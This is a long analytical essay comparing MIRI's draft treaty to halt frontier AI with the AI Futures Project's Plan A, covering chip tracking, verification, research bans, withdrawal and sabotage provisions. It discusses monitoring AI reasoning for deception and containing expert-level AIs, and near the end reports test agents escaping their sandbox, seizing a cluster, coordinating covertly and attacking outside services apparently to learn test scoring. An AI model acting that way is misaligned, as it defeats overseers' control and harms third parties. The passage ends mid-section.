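In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an answer on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "something would be lost" if people could not own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They argue that too low a limit would hold back a few people's interesting projects, while too high a limit would kill everyone.

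That comparison persuades only those who accept the danger. Transformer's reviewer called the book's remedies draconian but understandable, given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another reviewer objected that the chip rules follow from very specific beliefs, for instance that the threat will be a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Someone who expects many AIs to keep one another in check has less reason to watch every cluster of 17 chips. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, and that a halt would also help with other dangers, such as mass unemployment and war. Those arguments support a halt more clearly than they support a limit as low as 16 chips, which depends on how little computing power a dangerous model might one day need.

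## MIRI's draft agreement: interim rules, better verification and the end of the halt

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Much of the equipment that would make this easy does not exist yet, so the draft has two rules to maintain the halt until it does. Under Article VII, if the inspectorate judges that it cannot rule out prohibited work on some existing chips, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Under Article VI, a factory whose new AI chips nobody can track must stop making them until the inspectorate accepts its tracking.

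### Idle chips in place of missing technology

Neither rule requires new technology, because an inspector can confirm that a rack of chips has no power without knowing anything about its software. But the owner loses the work the chips would have done. At 2025 prices, a data center with 100,000 H100s holds about $3.1 billion worth of chips. If chips last four years, each idle year costs the owner almost $800 million, before counting lost customers. American meat plants operate under a milder version of this rule, since they cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

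Such losses give owners a good reason to admit inspectors and pay for better monitoring, but also a reason to press the inspectorate to accept methods that don't work well. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips are in American data centers, so this pressure would probably be strongest in the United States.

The power-off rule also has a gap. A data center can keep running until the inspectorate finds its methods inadequate, and the United States and China can each veto the inspectorate's decisions. As the draft is worded, either country could therefore veto a finding that would require its own chips to be switched off, and the other would have to open a dispute or threaten to leave. A factory without tracking, by contrast, has to stop at once and needs approval to restart. Requiring both countries' approval to keep a data center running would close the gap.

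The factory rule might be needed only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that most AI chips come from a process that only two or three plants can run. The monitors who track new chips from the factory could easily tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have far more high-speed memory. The Executive Council could also limit yearly production at factories that pass inspection, to prevent any country from building up a large stock and then leaving the agreement.

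Including Taiwan is awkward because China does not recognize it as a state and would not want it to sign the agreement as one. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though it is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

### Watching the chips that stay on

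At first, monitoring would rely mostly on people and simple equipment. Inspectors would have continuous access to each declared data center, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could re-run some of the work to check those declarations. The inspectorate could also restrict the chips' speed and memory, or slow the connections between chips, which hinders training much more than inference.

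This kind of monitoring has plenty of precedent. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment around the world, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But nuclear inspectors look for material that gives off radiation, while data center inspectors have to find out what a calculation is for.

Monitoring would vary by site. A data center previously used to train frontier models might need closer monitoring than others, while an intelligence agency's might have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic equipment. This could make the agreement easier to sign, but it would put the least mature technology in the places where a government could most easily hide something.

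Article VII also makes the inspectorate responsible for developing better verification methods, with the members' support. Scher and colleagues hope for secure controls inside the chips, which would let inspectors check chips remotely and allow a wider range of work, but these could take years to develop. The inspectorate would develop its methods during the halt, and the power-off rule would cover whatever it cannot yet check. The draft sets no deadline or budget for this work and leaves the details to an unwritten annex.

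### Why research has to stop too

The draft assumes that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could do after three years what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP now, which is 27 times as much (3 × 3 × 3). A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

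Other estimates of the yearly gain vary enormously. The last column of the table shows when a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4, which took 500 times as much compute.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 years |
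| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 8 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 to 9 years |
| The draft agreement | 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | About 10 times | 10^27 | 2.7 years |
| MIRI's later estimate | About 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.5 years |

The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's capability with less compute. That figure is an average over several capability levels, weighted by the author's judgment.

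Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities but took only 3% as much computing to train. The draft would leave today's strong models running, so anyone training a small model during the halt could use their answers. The sixtyfold rate therefore helps in estimating how soon a legal run could match Grok 4, but is of little use for estimating how soon one could surpass every existing model.

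*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) is more encouraging for the draft. It finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more computing, so a cap on training would remove the main source of progress. Training compute there grew almost 5,000-fold, while the algorithmic improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability. A secret project that stole the most efficient developer's methods could gain almost four years of progress at the draft's assumed rate.

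The cap may also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the most important inventions help large training runs much more than small ones. A well-known estimate of the gain over a decade is 22,000-fold, but at 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only 20-fold. If large runs are illegal, researchers gain less from such inventions. However, the experiments behind this finding stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI warns that applying the results at 10^23 FLOP is a heroic extrapolation. Epoch AI also suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better training data, which a cap on computing would do little to prevent.

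It seems reasonable to guess that, under a cap, the training compute needed to produce new abilities would fall by a factor of three each year. The compute needed to match existing models would probably fall faster.

The draft therefore restricts any research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on distributed training, better AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. The inspectorate would ban some of this research and allow the rest under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or modeling the climate, would remain legal. A 1946 US law already makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone discovers it, even if that person works for a private company.

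### Checking on researchers

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk companies. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 attendees at the main AI conferences, which is few enough to make tracking feasible.

Scher, who co-wrote the draft, later listed 28 possible measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Governments could start quickly with whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which he expects to be the best ways of finding secret projects. He suggests modeling the whistleblower programs on an American one for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

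Companies known to have the relevant skills would face different checks. An AI could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations to the inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure the AI sees all the code and that nobody can trick it. Staff from several departments could also sign statements that no banned research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a skilled cheat.

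Small experiments are the hardest to detect. An earlier MIRI study that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 FLOP. That is below both the draft's 16-chip limit and its threshold for monitoring training runs, so a researcher could have made these discoveries without an inspector noticing.

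Turning a discovery into a better model usually takes more chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would want to test them on a bigger cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review all training on monitored chips for new methods. This would prevent the project from using the world's largest data centers, though it would not find the secret laboratory.

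Prohibition would also drive most people out of the field. Scher guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 12%, and it would be 57 years before a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. Even so, a research ban that mostly works could add far more time to the halt than lowering the limit on training would.

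### When existing models can do the research

That estimate assumes people do the research. The draft lets everyone keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. They wanted to stop AI development before it produced systems that could automate AI research. If such systems already existed, they wrote, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

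This premise is much weaker at the end of 2026. AI companies report that their models already speed up the companies' research (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software and research tasks at which the best models succeed half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the trend has continued, the length has grown more than tenfold since MIRI made its judgment. Scher now expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

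Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. In his model, this requires AI to take over more of the research tasks and also to do more work with each chip. Automation alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks. If AI only did more work with each chip, the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research.

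Both have to improve fast enough to make up for the fact that new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli measures this as a return on research:

Return = growth rate of the improvement ÷ growth rate of research effort

Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. For efficiency, he estimates 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, barely enough. For the share of tasks, he gets 3.45 after a further adjustment for the tasks' dependence on one another. When he varied the inputs within the range of the published evidence, progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. He does not treat the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency gains.

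Neither condition includes the number of chips. In the model, a small secret project would start more slowly than a large company but could still accelerate. However, the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training new models, which a halt would restrict. The result shows that fixing the supply of chips may not be enough to stop progress, but it does not show that a halt would fail.

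The power-off rule would also be hard to apply if existing models can do banned research. Article VII covers prohibited activities in general, not only training, so a data center that really is running only inference might still be breaking the agreement, and power meters would not reveal it. Taken literally, the rule would then require the inspectorate to switch off every chip running such a model unless it could also check what the model was working on. This could shut down many of today's AI services, which the halt was supposed to leave running.

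There are ways to avoid this, but they are not ready. Software could scan everything users ask a model and everything it answers, as companies already do to catch people who want help making weapons. But users might disguise banned research, and proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder than running it. Governments could also allow only approved models to run on chips. However, Scher says that nobody can yet be sure that a model lacks a given ability, and similar technology has a poor record of stopping people from copying films and music.

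Both methods work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a legal, unmonitored cluster could run one. Deleting the dangerous models would also be hard to verify, because training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls proving that all of them are gone an unsolved problem.

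The limits on training would still help by stopping AI researchers, like human ones, from using the biggest data centers to turn their discoveries into stronger models. But AI researchers might find methods that make 10^22 FLOP enough to train such models, and they don't need salaries, attend conferences or give interviews. Scher says a secret project now needs both experts and computing power but may later need only computing power. A version of the draft for 2027 would have to put much more effort into finding small clusters and checking inference, the two jobs MIRI most hoped to avoid.

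### Six stages that test before they halt

The treaty text begins with the halt, but Appendix C describes a slower way to reach it, in six stages. Scher and colleagues present these stages as one possible path, not as a recommendation.

| Stage | What happens | Limits on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China begin tracking chips and researching verification | None |
| 2 | They exchange yearly reports on their most dangerous AI systems and announce large training runs in advance | None |
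| 3 | They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify chip use | Under negotiation |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | In force |
| 5 | Researchers work on making superintelligence safe | In force |
| 6 | The world applies their solutions and builds superintelligence | Lifted with safeguards |

If the tests in stage 3 succeeded, inspectors could let most chips keep running from the first day of the halt. The early stages require little of either government, and arms control has often begun with similar exchanges of information.

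The appendix sets no dates and no interim controls for the first three stages. If those stages took two years and the computing used for frontier training kept growing about fivefold a year, the largest models at the start of the halt would have been trained with 25 times as much computing as today's. The draft's rules would let people run them. The staged path would save money on idle chips but make the problem of research by existing models much worse.

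Scher and colleagues argue against this kind of delay elsewhere in the same paper. They seem to offer the stages because governments will not yet accept anything stronger. Governments could combine the two approaches by testing equipment and tracking chips now, while agreeing to halt before testing is finished if AI advances too quickly. The power-off rule makes that possible, because a country that halts early can switch off whatever it cannot verify. The appendix does not specify what would trigger an early halt.

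### Conditions for resuming

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protections against misuse, and one cautious project would carry out the development under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

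The treaty's articles don't make any of this a test for ending the halt. The suggestion does not specify how many years of success would be enough, which problems count or whose agreement would make a consensus. Governments that wanted to resume could therefore disagree with those that didn't about whether the conditions had been met, without either side being clearly wrong.

A better definition might not solve the problem, because the halt limits the evidence. Researchers could test their methods only on existing models and on new ones below the training limit. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, where a failure could be irreversible. Years of success on weaker models would be reassuring but would not show that the methods work on stronger ones. Governments could therefore end the halt only by accepting some risk that the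 methods would fail.

They might also have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this could work but would not rely on it, because a model good enough to solve the problem may itself be unsafe. If it did work, the abilities that make existing models a threat to the halt could help solve alignment and so end the halt. Inspectors would then have to distinguish alignment research from banned research, although both can involve training models and studying how they behave.

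The Executive Council would decide whether to end the halt. It could amend the agreement only by consensus, so at first the United States and China would both have to agree. All members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working. Other countries could make recommendations, but the council could ignore them. A country that believes superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth might reasonably want more say in the decision.

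The halt could also end gradually. The inspectorate can propose higher training limits or exceptions for work it considers safe, and its proposals take effect unless the United States or China objects. A series of small exceptions could let frontier training restart without anyone declaring it safe.

A veto can also weaken the halt. If algorithms improve despite the research ban, the limits have to be lowered. The head of the inspectorate can lower them immediately in an emergency, but the cut lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it, and either country could veto that approval.

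### Leaving the agreement

A country may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a phrase the draft takes from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In that time it must hand over all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to the council's control, or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI.

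These terms make an honest withdrawal almost pointless, because the main reason to leave would be to train AI. A government that wanted to do that would be more likely to expel the inspectors and keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centers, but left them out to keep the draft's methods of deterrence to a minimum. The switches would make leaving much harder, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

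The draft allows what it calls protective actions against attempts to build superintelligence, whether in member countries or outside the agreement. Any member with credible evidence of such an attempt may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, members should try measures such as sanctions first. The action must be proportionate and stop when the danger has passed, and the country taking it must publicly explain its purpose and targets. That country may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

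Yudkowsky called for similar strikes in 2023, but the draft adds rules about when they are justified. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out these rules deters cheating and makes abuse less likely. The Executive Council would review each action afterward. Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The draft also presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Runs of that size are cheap enough that a company secretly training an ordinary chatbot could in principle give another country grounds for action. The requirement of proportionality should rule out an airstrike in that case. A strike on a large secret project in the United States or China might be proportionate, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and the only barrier to retaliation would be a treaty promise.

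## The AI Futures Project's Plan A, July 2026

MIRI's draft would hold AI near its present level until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe, however long that takes. The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, expects a halt that long to collapse before the scientists finish. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would stop new training for about a year, then build more capable AI slowly under joint rules, and stop again once AI matches the best human experts.

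The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of how a race to superintelligence could go wrong. The group's *AI 2040* (2026) also tells a story, running from 2027 to 2040, but presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, the lead author, wants progress to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

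The authors wrote Plan A as a story because they think most AI policies stop looking workable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. An early draft of their own plan had this problem, because the two countries agreed to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it. The authors then added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology.

### Two pauses

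The table follows the timeline in Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*

| Year | What happens | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, owners declare their chips, and most other countries join | All new runs stop |
| 2030 | Joint rules take effect | Restarts |
| 2030–2035 | AI improves until it matches top human experts | Continues, mainly by adding chips |
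| 2035 | AI equals or surpasses top experts in every field | No further increase in capability |
| 2040 | Regulators gradually loosen the rules | Resumes, toward superintelligence |

During the first pause, nobody could train a new model while governments build the technology to verify the halt, but companies could still run finished models. In the story, this pause lasts about a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one to two years to develop (Alexander, 2026). If it takes longer than the pause, development would have to start before the deal, or training would have to restart with some of the tools unfinished.

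### Declaring the chips

The two governments would order chip factories to sell new chips only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check.

To account for existing chips, the owners of major data centers and their suppliers, including chip factories, would publish their large purchases and sales. Analysts in many countries would compare the lists. If a factory had sold chips that nobody reported buying, inspectors would know which chips to look for.

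The declarations would start with companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, they would cover every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, which in the story is about 2,800 H100-equivalents. This limit is much looser than the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, a company with just under 2,800 H100-equivalents would need 28 years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

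In the scenario, investigators cannot trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. They use satellite images to find half of the missing chips in data centers. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Alexander puts the share of existing chips found slightly lower, at 98.5%. The group's median estimate is that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

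The 2,800 figure implies a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so even 1% would be 2.8 million, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2. But if training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 until mid-2029, the largest run would take about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and the hidden chips would need about nine years to match it. This roughly agrees with the group's calculation, reported by Alexander, that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would shorten the time, and Plan A would publish many of them.

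### Checking what the chips do

During the 2029 pause, each country would fit the other's data centers with devices to verify that no new training is happening. This is easier than identifying every kind of work a chip might do, because inference can be repeated exactly. If an operator freezes a model and its code, an inspector with a trusted copy of both can reproduce any answer from the user's input, which is only about two megabytes for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A large training run would need at least a million times more data or computing than this check allows.

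Video makes the check harder because models that watch a screen or control a robot take in a great deal of data, and someone cheating could use the same connection to load new weights trained elsewhere. The equipment also has to exist in large numbers before the pause starts. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists the capacity to retrofit data centers among the work still to be done, although parts of it are under way.

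When training restarts, each country would keep its chips in licensed data centers that the other could audit. The information each country gets about a data center would depend on what the data center is used for.

| Subject | During the 2029 pause | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who bought and sold them, and where they are | The same, with new chips followed from the factory |
| Data centers serving customers | Proof that they are not training | The same, while customers' conversations stay private |
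| Data centers used for training | Proof that training has stopped | The size of each run, the methods used, and proof that the declared code is the code running |

Companies would keep their finished weights secret. Alexander guesses that the chip rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent.

Because inference stays private, a company could have its existing models work on better algorithms during the pause and use those algorithms when it ended. MIRI's draft has a similar gap, but the gap matters more in Plan A because the models in its story are close to automating AI research by 2029.

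### Why effort matters more than delay

Larsen and his co-authors care more about how much useful safety research people and AIs complete before superintelligence arrives than about the length of the delay. They do not think a longer delay is always safer. Co-author Eli Lifland compared Plan A with Plan D, in which companies race ahead and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety.

| Before AI could take over | Plan D | Plan A | Increase |
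|---|---|---|---|
| Time since AI automated coding | About 1 year | About 6 years | 6 times |
| Computing spent on safety, in H100-equivalent-years | 500,000 | 100 billion | 200,000 times |
| Work by safety researchers, in years | 200 | 1 million | 5,000 times |

Lifland calls such estimates rough best guesses. If they are even approximately right, most of the benefit comes from what happens during the delay. Stronger models could do much of the safety research, and researchers could study systems similar to the ones that will eventually be dangerous. By contrast, a long pause before the invention of the transformer would have produced safety research on designs that developers soon abandoned.

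Governments could also require designs that are safer but use computing power less efficiently. Plan A calls this loss of efficiency a safety tax. Today's models often reason in readable text, which lets people look for signs of deception. A model that reasoned only in its internal numbers might be more efficient but would be harder to monitor. Under a verified deal, every country could ban this kind of reasoning without falling behind the others.

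One co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. Lifland estimates a 42% chance under Plan A, across the ways governments might implement it, and 10% if the race continues.

Plan A assumes that people can safely use AIs as capable as top experts before they know how to align them. Alexander writes that the data centers' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, guards would search everyone who entered or left, and AIs from other companies would watch for suspicious behavior. He does not expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan includes a pause in 2035. Scher and colleagues would not rely on AIs to do alignment research at all. If they are right about the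 danger, five years of growing capability could use up the safest part of the delay.

### Why the plan adds chips

Plan A favors making AI stronger with more chips rather than better algorithms, because governments can guard a data center and switch it off, whereas a secret project can copy an algorithm and no government can take it back once it has leaked. More chips also make it easier to bear the safety tax. In the story, the world's AI computing power reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, roughly 200 times the total implied by the 2,800 figure.

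This growth makes the inspectors' job harder. A secret project that diverted 0.5% of the 2034 total would have 300 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had when the deal began. A stock of chips hidden in 2029 would not grow, so the main danger would be new chips diverted from the factories. Inspectors there would have to account for well over 99% of production.

In a supplement to the scenario, Larsen concludes that adding chips makes sense only if scaling quickly brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the arrangement for destroying the chips if the deal fails is also reliable.

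### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A calls that arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could quickly seize the American data centers, so the United States would destroy them first. China would likewise destroy its data centers in Canada before the United States could seize them.

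The chips would eventually also contain software that lets either government stop them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander (2026) concedes that this technology may not be ready in time and that governments might need cruder kill switches.

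Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach. The stored chips would match the balance of power before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of the active chips, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If the deal collapsed, China's computing power would therefore fall from more than half of the American level to a tenth, which gives China a strong reason to keep to the deal. The United States has less to fear from a collapse, because its lead over China would grow.

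The sabotage path in *Superintelligence Strategy* also relies on countries being able to disable each other's AI projects. Plan A would have them agree to this in advance and put their data centers where they would be easy to disable. The owner would normally destroy its own chips, so a collapse of the agreement would not have to begin with an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

### The dry tinder objection

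Forethought, a research group, compares the extra chips to flammable buildings put up while there is a fire outside the city. If the deal fails and the chips aren't destroyed, the race restarts with far more computing power than before. AI could then improve itself much faster, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast:

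Speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

| Year the deal fails | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | Two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | 14 hours |

At these speeds, a country could win before its rival had finished checking for cheating. Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a violation quickly enough, especially if the violator had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the equipment. The violator might also disable its kill switches and send troops to defend its data centers.

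Forethought worries most about whether anyone would go through with the destruction. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear standoff would here discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If China caught the United States breaking the deal and destroyed the American data centers, it would lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere. China would do better in the race by keeping its chips. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the 2030s could make up most of the physical economy.

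A government would probably carry out the threat to bomb the data centers only if it still believed that a fast race would end in disaster for everyone. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AIs that would bomb them without waiting for a human to approve it. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

One defense of Plan A is that safety research would continue until the deal failed. An intelligence explosion in 2039 would be much faster than one in 2030, but people would know far more about aligning AI. The benefit is smaller if the deal fails in 2033, after only three years of research. The objection also depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. If chip shortages would have prevented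 an explosion, the extra chips could make one possible.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards adding no more chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Under that approach, more research would leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might be harder to monitor. But governments could easily switch to adding chips later, while getting rid of billions of chips would be very hard. This is a good reason to start with fewer chips, especially because Larsen makes growth conditional on verification and destruction methods that nobody has tested at scale.

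### Publishing the research

Plan A would publish almost all AI research, whereas MIRI's draft would ban much of it and keep some secret. Rival companies and independent scientists could then spot dangerous methods, or training that makes a model secretly loyal to its owner. National regulators could check one another's work without having to trust a single global agency. Companies would also have less reason to look for better algorithms, since competitors could immediately copy them.

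The price is that secret projects could copy them too. One co-author compared three levels of openness.

| Approach | Capability progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all research | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate researchers and auditors | 7% | Almost none |

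In the AI Futures Project forum discussion, one reader objected that regulating large data centers would achieve little if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which the reader thought might happen. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for sharing advanced work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. He was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could reduce the harm. Another reader pointed out that secrecy would still leave the American and Chinese governments with the algorithm, and either could use it without the other knowing.

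Publication helps people catch mistakes, but it conflicts with Plan A's aim of keeping progress reversible, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous algorithm once it is published. Plan A tries to avoid this by having regulators steer companies toward larger training runs instead of new algorithms, and by keeping weights secret. Even so, it would be easier for a government to start with edited reports and publish more later than to do the reverse.

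### The surveillance objection

Several critics said that tracking the world's AI chips would create a surveillance state. Alexander answers that Plan A would regulate chips much as the United States regulates Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies keep their stock secure, and most people hardly notice. He estimates that the chip industry, which is now about as regulated as the average industry, would move into the most heavily regulated 5%. He notes that the Trump administration introduced several similar rules in January 2026 and that few people complained about dictatorship.

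Ordinary phones and laptops would stay outside the system. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to link together secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

Alexander concedes one larger loss of freedom. From 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks the cost of training might have ended such releases anyway, and that published algorithms would let companies in several countries build comparable models. But he worries that governments might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish algorithms.

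His answer deals well with the charge that officials would watch ordinary people. The comparison with drugs is weaker for the companies, since no foreign rival inspects American drug factories or can shut them down. It may also weaken with time. Alexander says AI chips get 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. At that rate, the computing power of a $40,000 H100 would cost about $1,100 after ten years, and it would be harder to distinguish an AI chip from a home computer. He acknowledges that such a deal becomes impossible once people can train dangerous AI on a university lab's hardware.

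### What starts and ends the pauses

The first pause begins when the American president decides that the race is too dangerous and China agrees to a deal. No test result or compute threshold triggers it. The pause ends when the two countries have enough verification in place to restart training under joint rules. If the verification equipment were not ready within a year, they would have to extend the pause or accept weaker checks.

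The second pause starts when AI matches the best humans in every field and ends when regulators are confident that AIs are aligned. In the story, this happens in 2040, but Alexander says the authors chose that year to move the plot along, and that the world should wait until 2100 if necessary.

Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%, which makes such patience difficult. If that risk is the same every year, the deal has slightly less than an even chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040.

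The plan also does not say how the two governments would reach these decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how the countries would watch and destroy each other's chips, but gives no procedure for agreeing on what the chips may do. If the United States considered AI safe enough to continue in 2038 and China did not, the plan would offer them only ordinary diplomacy and the threat of destroying everything.

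Kokotajlo told forum readers that Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of an immediate and indefinite halt, might be better than Plan A. Plan S is simpler, so regulators have fewer ways to get it wrong. The group still prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done by then. A halt would look better to someone who expects the agreement to last or thinks that human-level AIs are too dangerous to use as researchers.

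A halt that began now would apply to weaker models and far fewer chips than Plan A's freeze. It would have to rely on inspectors and crude controls at first, but Plan A's freeze might not be much better equipped unless governments start developing the technology soon. Plan A also depends on the world reaching 2029 safely, and its authors disagree about the timing. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, according to Hamamoto. If that happens, the intelligence explosion that Plan A is meant to prevent could begin before the deal takes effect.

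## From the staff letter to a three-month interim deal, July to December 2026

The AI Futures Project set Plan A's deal in 2029. In July 2026, the month it published the plan, an incident at OpenAI made an earlier emergency easier to imagine. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. According to IFP, they then launched joint attacks on outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

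### What the employees asked for

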